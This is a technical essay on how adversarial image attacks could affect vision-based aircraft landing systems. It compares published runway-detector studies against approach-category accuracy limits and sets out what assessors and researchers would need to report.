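A pilot who can see outside may still misidentify the runway. In July 2017, the crew of an Air Canada A320 due to land at San Francisco just before midnight lined up with a parallel taxiway where four airliners were waiting. AVweb's *NTSB Releases Video Of 2017 Air Canada Incident* reports that the captain apparently mistook the taxiway lights for runway lights, possibly because the other parallel runway was closed and dark.

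The crew began a go-around at 84 ft, after flying over the first waiting aircraft, and the A320 descended to 59 ft before climbing. According to KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO*, investigators estimated that it missed another aircraft by 10 to 20 ft.

Here, the error came from what the pilots thought they saw, and the ILS could have provided an independent check. The official findings, reproduced in RecallCheck's *Airbus A320-211*, list the crew's failure to tune the ILS for backup lateral guidance as a contributing factor. They also list fatigue and expectation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

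The same tendency could weaken a pilot's check of a vision-based landing system. If the display places a steady box around a taxiway, a tired pilot at night may accept it, particularly if the taxiway also looks like a runway from the cockpit. An attack that makes one surface look like another might deceive both the pilot and the network. For identification errors, independent lateral guidance is therefore better evidence of safety than the pilot's view alone.

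### Clear weather, low cloud and no pilot

In clear daylight, a pilot who can see the runway from 1,000 ft has 77 seconds to notice and correct an error before reaching the threshold. Large position errors should become obvious in that time, and smaller ones become easier to see as the aircraft descends. The main risks are a pilot who watches the display instead of the runway, a misidentified surface, and an error that begins very late.

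EASA's *Decision No. 2003/6/RM* (2003), which the current rules have replaced, offers a precedent for relying on the pilot's view. It allowed higher wind limits for automatic landings if the manufacturer could show that the pilot would detect poor performance by looking outside, but only when the decision height was 200 ft or more.

With low cloud, an error can grow unseen until the decision height. On a Category I approach with the lowest permitted decision height, the pilot then has 12 seconds before the threshold to look up, find the lights, judge the aircraft's position and act. The pilot can probably manage a 10 m sideways error, but a 10 m height error is less certain because there may be only approach lights to judge it by. If the aircraft is well below the correct path, it also reaches the decision height farther from the runway, where the pilot is less likely to see anything. The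 approach then ends in a go-around, as at Paris, provided there is enough room beneath the aircraft.

On a Category II approach, the pilot has 4 seconds. In Category III operations without a decision height, the crew may see nothing useful before touchdown. An assessor should therefore give the pilot's view little or no credit in both cases.

An aircraft without a pilot needs an automatic rule for every case in which a pilot would go around. A rule based only on the deviations measured by the camera has the same weakness as relying on centred needles. Useful rules would break off the approach when the camera disagrees with an independent sensor, when a monitor withdraws the camera's position estimate, or when the aircraft reaches a set height without independent confirmation of the runway. A remote pilot helps only if the video link is fast enough and the attack has not altered the images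 the pilot sees.

The automatic system also needs guidance for the go-around itself. EASA says a complete failure of the ground guidance must not disable an automatic go-around. A similar rule would make sense for cameras, because a forward-facing camera may lose sight of the runway when the aircraft raises its nose to climb (by 11° at Paris).

### How often crews continue

Crews do not always go around, even when there is a clear sign of trouble. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 96% of approaches are stable, and crews go around on only about 3% of the rest. At those rates, about 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would continue about 3,880 of them.

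Blajev and Curtis used worldwide surveys of pilots and airline managers to find out why crews often don't go around when policy requires it. Pilots considered the go-around criteria unrealistic for everyday flying, were not very aware of the risks, and communicated poorly about the decision. Managers seldom followed up when crews ignored the policy.

The 3% figure makes it unsafe to assume that a crew will go around just because a rule says so. However, it should not be taken as the share of dangerous attacks that a crew would respond to. Many unstable approaches are only slightly outside the criteria, for instance a few knots too fast, and Blajev and Curtis say that some criteria may call for a go-around when the risk is very low. Pilots probably react more often when they see that they are about to miss the runway.

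A stable approach can still end in an unsafe landing. Blajev and Curtis report that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the runway excursions in a 16-year study. In just over half of the landing excursions, the approach was fully stable and became unstable only during the landing. They therefore recommend separating the definition of a stable approach from the decision to go around, so that pilots keep considering a go-around after passing the last gate.

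An automatic warning can also fail to end an approach. In the Sydney incident described earlier, the crew received a caution soon after the Boeing 767 began its steep descent. ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026) reports that they discussed changing to a localizer-only approach but continued the approach. The pilot monitoring the instruments did not call out the deviation or advise a go-around. The crew levelled off before the controller's low-altitude alert reached them.

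Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches and landings may be the most effective single improvement, because they make the decision to break off an approach less subjective. For a camera system, such an alert would need a position measured independently of the camera.

An assessor should report the result of an attack with and without a successful intervention by the crew. It is reasonable to rely on the crew if they have an independent cue and the error is large enough to show on it in time for them to go around. The assessor should support the assumed response with simulator trials in which the pilots do not expect the attack. Asking pilots whether they would have gone around is much weaker evidence.

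### The cost of needless go-arounds

Go-arounds carry risks of their own, which is a reason not to design the system to break off the approach at the slightest doubt. Flight crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis reviewed 64 published accidents and serious incidents involving go-arounds between 2000 and 2012, and their team rated the go-around itself as high risk in 18 and moderate risk in 25. They did not choose these cases at random, so the proportions do not apply to ordinary go-arounds.

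For Category II and III, EASA allows the landing system's performance or reliability to cause a go-around below 500 ft on at most 5% of approaches. That is 5,000 go-arounds in 100,000 approaches, about 40 times the 120 that follow unstable approaches. If one in ten of those 5,000 were potentially hazardous, a system at the limit would cause a potentially hazardous go-around on one approach in 200. The 5% limit is therefore a maximum for certification and not a good target for everyday operation.

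A false alarm rate that seems low for single images can still exceed this limit. At six images a second, the camera takes about 220 images as our airliner descends from 500 ft to the threshold. If every alarm caused a go-around and alarms were independent from image to image, false alarms would end 0.2% of approaches at the residual test's rate of 1 in 100,000 images, and about 7% at the rate of 1 in 3,000 calculated earlier for a slightly overconfident network. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce these shares but also delay the response to a real attack.

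Stricter deviation alerts have a similar cost. To test Category II aircraft, EASA uses a formula for the probability that the largest deviation on an approach exceeds an alert setting x:

P = e^(−x²/(2λ²))

λ describes how widely the largest deviations vary between approaches. An aircraft that only just keeps localizer alerts to 5% of approaches at 25 µA has a λ of 10.2 µA. Halving the setting to 12.5 µA, or about 10 m at 100 ft, would make the alert operate on 47% of its approaches. A designer who wants an alert to catch 10 m sideways errors therefore has to make the aircraft fly more accurately first.

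An attacker may also want to cause go-arounds. An attack that makes the camera system reject every approach to one runway uses fuel, adds to the crew's workload and may force aircraft to divert, even though it does not steer them into the ground. EASA's 5% limit covers the system's own performance and does not set a tolerable rate for attacks. An assessor should still report how many approaches an attack would interrupt, and at what height, because a go-around from 1,000 ft leaves much more room for mistakes than one from 50 ft.

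## Comparing reported attacks with the requirements

Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image can make a runway detector fail almost completely. But as of early December 2026, no published study appears to report how many metres an attack would move an aircraft along each axis during an approach. In the attacks on runway networks published in 2025 and 2026, researchers seem to have altered only image files. Nobody appears to have published a test in which a camera filmed a deliberately altered runway during a real approach.

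### Four verdicts

None of the studies below names an approach category, so the verdicts use the Category I limits at 200 ft.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Cannot be converted | the study lacks the data needed to calculate an error in metres on each axis |
| Within tolerance | no more than 16 m cross-track and 4 m vertically |
| Exceeds accuracy only | beyond 16 m or 4 m, but within 40 m cross-track and 10 m vertically |
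| Exceeds an alert or touchdown limit | beyond 40 m or 10 m, or a touchdown outside the landing box |

These limits apply to the whole position error under attack, including any error the system had beforehand.

The limits apply when an attack makes the system detect the runway in the wrong place, because that counts as misleading guidance. If the system fails to detect the runway, that counts as a loss of guidance, and the continuity requirement is the right measure.

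### The results side by side

Four studies tested networks that find a runway from the air. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) attacked two common types of detector. Theau and Ducoffe, at Airbus, searched for the changes in camera roll and contrast that most disturb a corner detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (Li, Angelov and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to resist altered images. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) tried to prove that small image changes cannot move the keypoints found by a Boeing network.

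The table also includes *GUARDIAN* (2026), because it follows an attacked aircraft over time, although that aircraft is taxiing.

| Study and system | Distance | Undisturbed error | Result under disturbance | Duration | Monitor or controller | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lébé and colleagues: two standard runway detectors | 280 to 6,000 m, combined | average precision of 95.1% and 96.5% | average precision of 1.6% to 16.0% | single images | none | cannot be converted |
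| Theau and Ducoffe: corner detector with PnP | 280 to 6,000 m, combined | median of 201 m, all axes combined | median above 1,000 m, all axes combined | single images | none | cannot be converted |
| Li and colleagues: network that estimates position and orientation | combined | 19.5% on synthetic images, 26.3% on real ones | 21.4% and 29.0%, six quantities averaged | single images | none | cannot be converted |
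| Kouvaros and colleagues: detector of 16 runway keypoints | not given | not given | no movement where proved, at least one pixel in counterexamples | single images | none | within tolerance where proved, otherwise cannot be converted |
| *GUARDIAN*: taxiing aircraft | on the runway | stays on the runway from most starting positions | can pass 10 m from the centreline | continuous | steering controller, with and without a safety filter | cannot be converted to an approach |

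The only favourable verdict applies to very small image changes. Because data are missing, no camera study receives either verdict for excessive error, so the absence of these verdicts is not evidence that the systems are safe.

### What a detection score leaves out

Lébé and colleagues report the most severe failures, but their results are the least informative about a landing. They tested two detector designs, SSD and FCOS, and a hardened version of each that limits how strongly a small change in the image can affect the output. They attacked 1,000 images from LARD 2.0 with full knowledge of each network. The permitted change would alter each colour value by less than 0.1% of its range if it were spread evenly over an image.

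The table gives average precision in per cent, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on classification | Attack on box position | Attack that adds false runways | Attack that removes runways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SSD, hardened | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
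| FCOS, hardened | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

The lowest score, 1.6%, came from the attack on box position. As calculated earlier, a box can fail this test while its sideways error is still within the Category I lateral accuracy. The score would have been equally low if the boxes had moved by 500 m or disappeared.

The result for the attack that adds false runways is also ambiguous, because extra boxes with high confidence lower the average precision even if the correct box is still in place. The aircraft is in danger only if its software then selects a false runway, which depends on the selection rule and on whether the system already has an estimate of where the runway should be.

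Hardening helped against every attack, but the hardened FCOS detector performed worse on unaltered images. The attack on box position remained the most damaging in both hardened designs, perhaps partly because the researchers did not constrain the final step that positions the box. This is a concern for landing systems because a displaced runway is harder to notice than a missing one.

### One percentage for six quantities

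Li and colleagues tested a network that estimates the distance to the runway, the vertical and lateral path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. These are most of the quantities an assessor needs, but the study averages their errors into a single percentage, called the detection error.

On synthetic images, seven kinds of attack raised this average from 19.5% to 21.4%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. Li and colleagues do not say what the percentages are relative to. If each is a percentage of the correct value, and one of the six quantities accounts for the whole increase, the error in that quantity grows by 6 × 1.9 = 11.4 percentage points. The next table shows what this would mean at 200 ft.

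| Quantity responsible for the whole increase | Added error at 200 ft | Verdict on the added error alone |
|---|---|---|
| Roll | no position error | within tolerance |
| Distance, with height from another sensor | 99 m along-track, or 5 m vertically | exceeds accuracy only |
| Vertical path angle | 7 m vertically | exceeds accuracy only |

On real images, the increase was 2.7 points. If the vertical path angle accounted for all of it, the added error would be 9.9 m, just under the usual Category I alert limit. The published average could therefore come from either a harmless attack or one that nearly reaches the limit.

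The error without an attack is a bigger problem. If the vertical path angle were wrong by the average of 19.5%, the height error at 200 ft would be about 12 m, so a small increase under attack would not be reassuring. A percentage is also a poor measure of error in the lateral angle, because the correct angle on the centreline is zero.

The study shows that protective training matters. Without it, the network had an error of 52.5% on attacked synthetic images. Li and colleagues give no error for the unprotected network on unaltered images, so readers cannot tell how much of the 52.5% the attacks caused. They also used the same kinds of attack for training and testing, so the protected network may do worse against other kinds.

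### The Airbus study of roll and contrast

Theau and Ducoffe's measure is closer to a flight requirement because they convert the error into a position error in metres. In August 2026 they reported tests on 100 images from LARD 2.0, in which they rotated each image to simulate banking and changed its contrast to simulate a change in light. For each image, a search program looked for the worst combination of rotation and contrast within set ranges.

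With up to 10° of roll in either direction and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median position error rose above 1,000 m, the study's threshold for failure. The search took two seconds of computing time per image to reach this error. The study has no flight controller and treats every image separately, so this result does not mean that an aircraft would drift off course in two seconds.

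These are worst-case conditions, and no runway or camera was physically altered. The search could choose the most harmful angle for each image independently, whereas a real aircraft rolls smoothly from one image to the next. The rotated images also have mirrored scenery in their corners, where a real camera would show new terrain.

#### Why 201 m cannot be compared with 16 m or 4 m

Even without any disturbance, the median position error was about 201 m. This is about 50 times the 4 m vertical requirement, but the two figures are not directly comparable, for three reasons.

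First, the 201 m error combines all three axes. In the earlier random-error calculations for full-pose estimation, the along-track error was about ten times the vertical error. If the Airbus errors have the same proportions, 201 m corresponds to roughly 200 m along-track, 18 to 20 m vertically and 11 to 17 m sideways.

Second, half of all errors are larger than the median, but only 5% may exceed the accuracy requirement. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% value is about 2.9 times the median, so a median vertical error of 18 to 20 m would correspond to a 95% error of 53 to 58 m.

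Third, the 16 m and 4 m requirements apply at the lowest height of the approach. The study also gives the median error as 5.9% of the distance, which suggests a typical distance of just over 3 km. At 3.3 km from the threshold, the aircraft is about 190 m high, and an ILS glide path could be about 14 m too low before its monitor had to act. The estimated vertical error would still be too large, but by a factor of about four instead of 50.

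Part of the error comes from the low resolution of the images. The LARD 2.0 images that Bougacha and colleagues describe are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, which gives a focal length of about 890 pixels, compared with 7,350 for the 25 mm camera used earlier. At 3.3 km, a 45 m runway is 12 pixels wide, and one extra pixel of width shortens the computed distance by about 250 m. An aircraft with a longer lens and an equally good network would compute distance much more accurately.

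*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports another result for undisturbed images from the same collection. Its network had a median corner error of 1.91 pixels, which the paper describes as typically acceptable for PnP. The mean was higher, at 4.39 pixels, because some runways were largely hidden or partly outside the picture.

Whether this pixel error is acceptable for a landing depends on the camera. If the corner errors are random and the network's pixels are the same size as the original image's, full-pose estimation from 200 ft would have a vertical standard deviation of about 4 m. The 95% error would be about 8 m, twice the strict requirement. With the 25 mm camera, the same pixel error would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 m.

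#### What a breakdown by axis would add

Using the limit of 1,000 m in any direction can rank errors in the wrong order. The table compares two errors at 3.3 km from the threshold, for a system that gets both distance and height from the camera.

| Error | Total | Result in the Airbus test | Effect on the flight path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 1,000 m too short, height too low in the same proportion | just over 1,000 m | failure | aircraft appears about 5 m below the path |
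| Height 100 m too high, distance correct | 100 m | success | autopilot descends about 100 m below the path |

The first error would still be serious if the aircraft used the camera's estimated height, which is 57 m too low, to judge when it had reached decision height. But the second error would put the aircraft less than 90 m above the runway's elevation while it was still 3.3 km away. An assessor could tell the two apart immediately if errors were listed by axis.

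The sign of each error also matters, because a rotation that shifts the estimate left in one image and right in the next may hardly move the aircraft.

#### Lost runways scored as 5,000 m

Theau and Ducoffe record an error of 5,000 m if the network misses the runway or finds fewer than four corners. They need some value to keep the search running, but this choice records loss of guidance on the same scale as misleading guidance.

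Two hypothetical systems are each tested on 100 images. The first loses the runway in 60 images and is accurate in the rest, so its median error is 5,000 m and its success rate is 40%. The second reports a position 900 m from the true one in every image, so its median error is 900 m and its success rate is 100%. The first system would probably cause a go-around if it warned the crew, while the second could cause a crash.

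The study's results by distance also don't show whether the failures were mostly missed runways, mostly false positions or a mixture. Closer than 2,600 m, a roll of about 15° was enough to make the system fail on more than 90% of images. Farther away, it took about 30°.

The network may tolerate less roll near the runway than far from it because its training images showed less roll at close range. Bougacha and colleagues limited roll in the LARD 2.0 images to 10° within 2,500 m of the threshold but allowed 30° beyond 4,500 m. If this explains the difference between near and far images, more varied training images could remove much of the weakness.

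A 15° bank would also be unusual 2,600 m from the threshold. On a 3° path, an airliner is at about 500 ft there and should be making only small changes of heading. The smallest roll at which any dangerous position appears would be a more useful figure, because a safety problem starts at a failure rate far below 90%.

In these tests, a standard attack method did no better than random sampling, while the search program found much larger errors. Other studies that report little effect from attacks may therefore have used a weak search, and their results should not count as proof of robustness.

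### What formal proofs can establish

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every change within a stated range, whereas a test can only show that the particular changes tried did no harm. Kouvaros and colleagues applied formal verification to a Boeing network that finds 16 keypoints on a runway: its four corners and 12 points on the painted markings.

They required that none of the 16 points move by even one pixel. In the numbers below, pixel brightness is assumed to run from 0 to 1.

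| Change to the image | Largest change | Images proved robust, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.00000001 | 20 |
| Noise in every pixel | 0.001 | 0 |

If no keypoint moves, the computed position does not change. In the proved cases, the error caused by an attack is therefore within tolerance, whatever the camera or distance. The proofs do not establish how accurate the position was before the attack.

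The noise result is weaker evidence than it appears, both of vulnerability and of robustness. At a noise level of 0.001, the program found harmful examples for eight images but reached its three-hour limit on the other 12, which might still be robust. The largest noise level at which it proved every image robust is far below the noise of any real camera.

An example counted as harmful may also be harmless in flight, since it can involve just one of the 16 keypoints moving by one pixel. However, each pixel in the network's input spans about 36 camera pixels, because the picture is shrunk from 4,000 pixels across to 112. If the picture covered 60°, a one-pixel shift seen from 200 ft would be about 9 m at the threshold. The other 15 keypoints would reduce its effect by an amount that depends on their positions.

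The network was more robust when the program could change only a small area around each keypoint. It withstood noise of 0.01 on every image when the areas were two pixels wide, but on none when they were 64 pixels wide. This is mildly encouraging for cases where dirt or glare hides a small part of the runway.

#### Starting from the permitted position error

The rule that no point may move is stricter than a landing requires. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) instead starts from the permitted position error and calculates how far each keypoint may move. It names automatic landing as a possible use and acknowledges that the result is too cautious because each keypoint has a separate allowance.

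In the earlier example with the 25 mm camera at 200 ft and full-pose estimation, corner shifts of 6 pixels in the worst directions cause a 4 m vertical error. A separate allowance for each corner would therefore have to stay below 6 pixels. It would reject a 34-pixel shift of all four corners to the right, even though that shift changes only the computed heading.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) solves this problem by limiting how the keypoints move together. Its method accepts any limits that can be written as linear inequalities. For small shifts, position error is nearly proportional to how far the corners move, so "less than 4 m vertically" could be one of those inequalities. Finding no violation proves the network robust for the chosen images, but finding one is inconclusive because the method overestimates the range of outputs the network can produce.

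Luo and Liu demonstrated their method on pictures of parked aeroplanes, and they describe verifying keypoint detectors as largely unexplored. Applying the method to a runway, with limits from an actual approach category, seems the most direct way to judge a detector against more than a sample of attacks.

Guarantees for whole detectors are less advanced. Lébé and colleagues mention a runway detector that Nirala and Sarkar certified on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, and a method by Chiang and colleagues that guarantees limits on the coordinates of a box. The latter method is closer to what an assessor needs, but it runs the network about 2,000 times for each detection, which would be about 12,000 runs a second at six images a second.

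### From altered files to altered runways

An attacker who changes the physical scene has a harder task than one who changes an image file. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) explains that a pattern viewed from the air must keep working as distance, apparent size, viewing angle, light and weather change. It also cites evidence that differences between cameras can strongly affect the result. The study is about detecting vehicles, but the same difficulties apply to detecting runways.

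As our airliner descends on approach, the runway threshold appears about six times as wide at 200 ft as at 1,000 ft. Its apparent width then triples again in the eight seconds between 200 ft and 100 ft. A pattern that works at one distance may have no effect a few seconds later.

An attack may need to work for only a few seconds close to the ground, so a physical test would be most informative between 200 ft and touchdown.

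*GUARDIAN* examines a persistent attack in a simulation of taxiing. The network received camera images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple controller steered the aircraft. Without a safety filter, a digital attack could take the aircraft past the runway limit of 10 m from the centreline, which is also beyond the 8.2 m that EASA allows for automatic steering after landing. Like the earlier taxiing results, this one does not transfer directly to an approach, and a real landing camera would have far more pixels.

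An older study of radio guidance reports how far from the intended point an aircraft lands under attack, which camera studies do not. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) simulated automatic landings with false ILS guidance. The aircraft touched down 18 m to more than 50 m from the intended point.

If these distances are sideways, as the paper's references to off-runway landings suggest, they exceed the touchdown limit. At 18 m, the outboard wheels of the aircraft in the earlier touchdown example would be 23 m from the centreline, just off the edge of a 45 m wide runway.

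The assessor needs no filter model or image conversion to reach this verdict, because the touchdown position already includes the autopilot's response and the duration of the error. The verdict does not show that a camera attack could have the same effect. An attack would have to move the runway's near corners by about 150 pixels in the 25 mm camera's image, or about 18 pixels in a LARD 2.0 image, to make the runway appear 18 m to one side at 200 ft.

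### The best case for concern

Very small shifts in the image can cause dangerous position errors. With the LARD 2.0 camera at 200 ft, moving the corners 1.7 pixels in the worst directions would cause a 10 m vertical error under full-pose estimation. Under position-only estimation, the same error would require a shift of about 2.5 pixels. The median error without an attack was 1.91 pixels in one of the studies above, so a harmful shift could be no larger than the network's usual errors if it consistently moved the corners in the wrong directions.

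Networks also make consistent mistakes over real or simulated runways without an attacker. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), a taxiing aircraft steered by a camera left the runway. When the researchers covered one runway marking in the images, the aircraft taxied successfully. That ordinary marking had misled the network for as long as it stayed in view.

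If a landing camera made the same kind of mistake near the ground, a monitor designed for one faulty corner might not detect it, and needles driven by the same camera might not show it.

Each step of this argument has some support, but no study has demonstrated all the steps together. The argument is strongest when a camera is the only source of guidance in poor visibility, and nobody has published attack results for that case.

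### The best case for doubt

In the most damaging reported attacks, the attacker changes the image after the camera has taken it. Someone with that much access to the aircraft's computers might be able to change the computed position directly, in which case the network's weakness would matter little. There is no evidence yet that an attacker outside the aircraft can cause a lasting position error by physically changing a runway.

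There is little evidence on physical features, and it is mixed. Fremont and colleagues added a simulated tyre mark to the runway in their taxiing tests, but dropped it after finding that its effect was negligible. The mark was not designed to mislead the network, so the result is better evidence about accidental marks than about deliberate ones.

A complete landing system also has protections that a network tested on single images lacks. The system built by Shoouri and colleagues filters out runway points that jump too far, and it takes its height from a barometric altimeter because heights estimated from images were less reliable. An attack on its camera cannot directly falsify the height, although a wrong distance can still cause a path error.

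The case for doubt is the stronger one when the camera only advises a pilot who is flying in clear weather and has over a minute to notice a large error. It is much weaker when the pilot cannot see the runway or there is no pilot.

### What a useful study should publish

To judge whether an attack endangers a landing, an assessor needs the following from the study:

1. **Use of the system:** the type of approach, the range of distances, and whether the camera advises, cross-checks or guides.
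2. **Geometry:** the focal length in pixels, the size of the image at each processing step, the runway's dimensions, and the source of the aircraft's orientation.
3. **Undisturbed error:** cross-track, vertical and along-track errors on the same images without the attack, in bands of distance.
4. **Error under attack:** the same three errors with their signs, including the median, the 95% value and the largest.
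5. **Type of failure:** separate counts of missed runways, wrong surfaces and displaced runways, with no substitute distance for a missed one.
6. **Duration:** the number of consecutive images affected, any gaps, and the heights at which the error begins and ends.
7. **Monitoring:** the share of attacked images that each monitor rejects, and the share of unaltered images that it rejects needlessly.
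8. **Effect on the aircraft:** the largest deviation with a controller in the loop, and the position, sideways speed and descent rate at touchdown.
9. **Test conditions:** whether the attack was digital or physical, what the attacker knew, and which runways, cameras, light and weather the tests covered.
10. **Strength of the test:** a comparison with random changes of the same size.

The first six items are enough to reach one of the four verdicts. The seventh and eighth show whether the system would stop using the false position and where the aircraft would end up. The taxiing analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues is a good model for these two, because it calculates the probability that the system aborts separately from the probability that the aircraft strays too far. A single failure rate would count needless go-arounds and landings off the runway together.

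Most of the list would fit in one file that gives, for every image, the true position, the estimated position with and without the attack, and each monitor's decision. Researchers could release that file without the altered images or the method that produced them.
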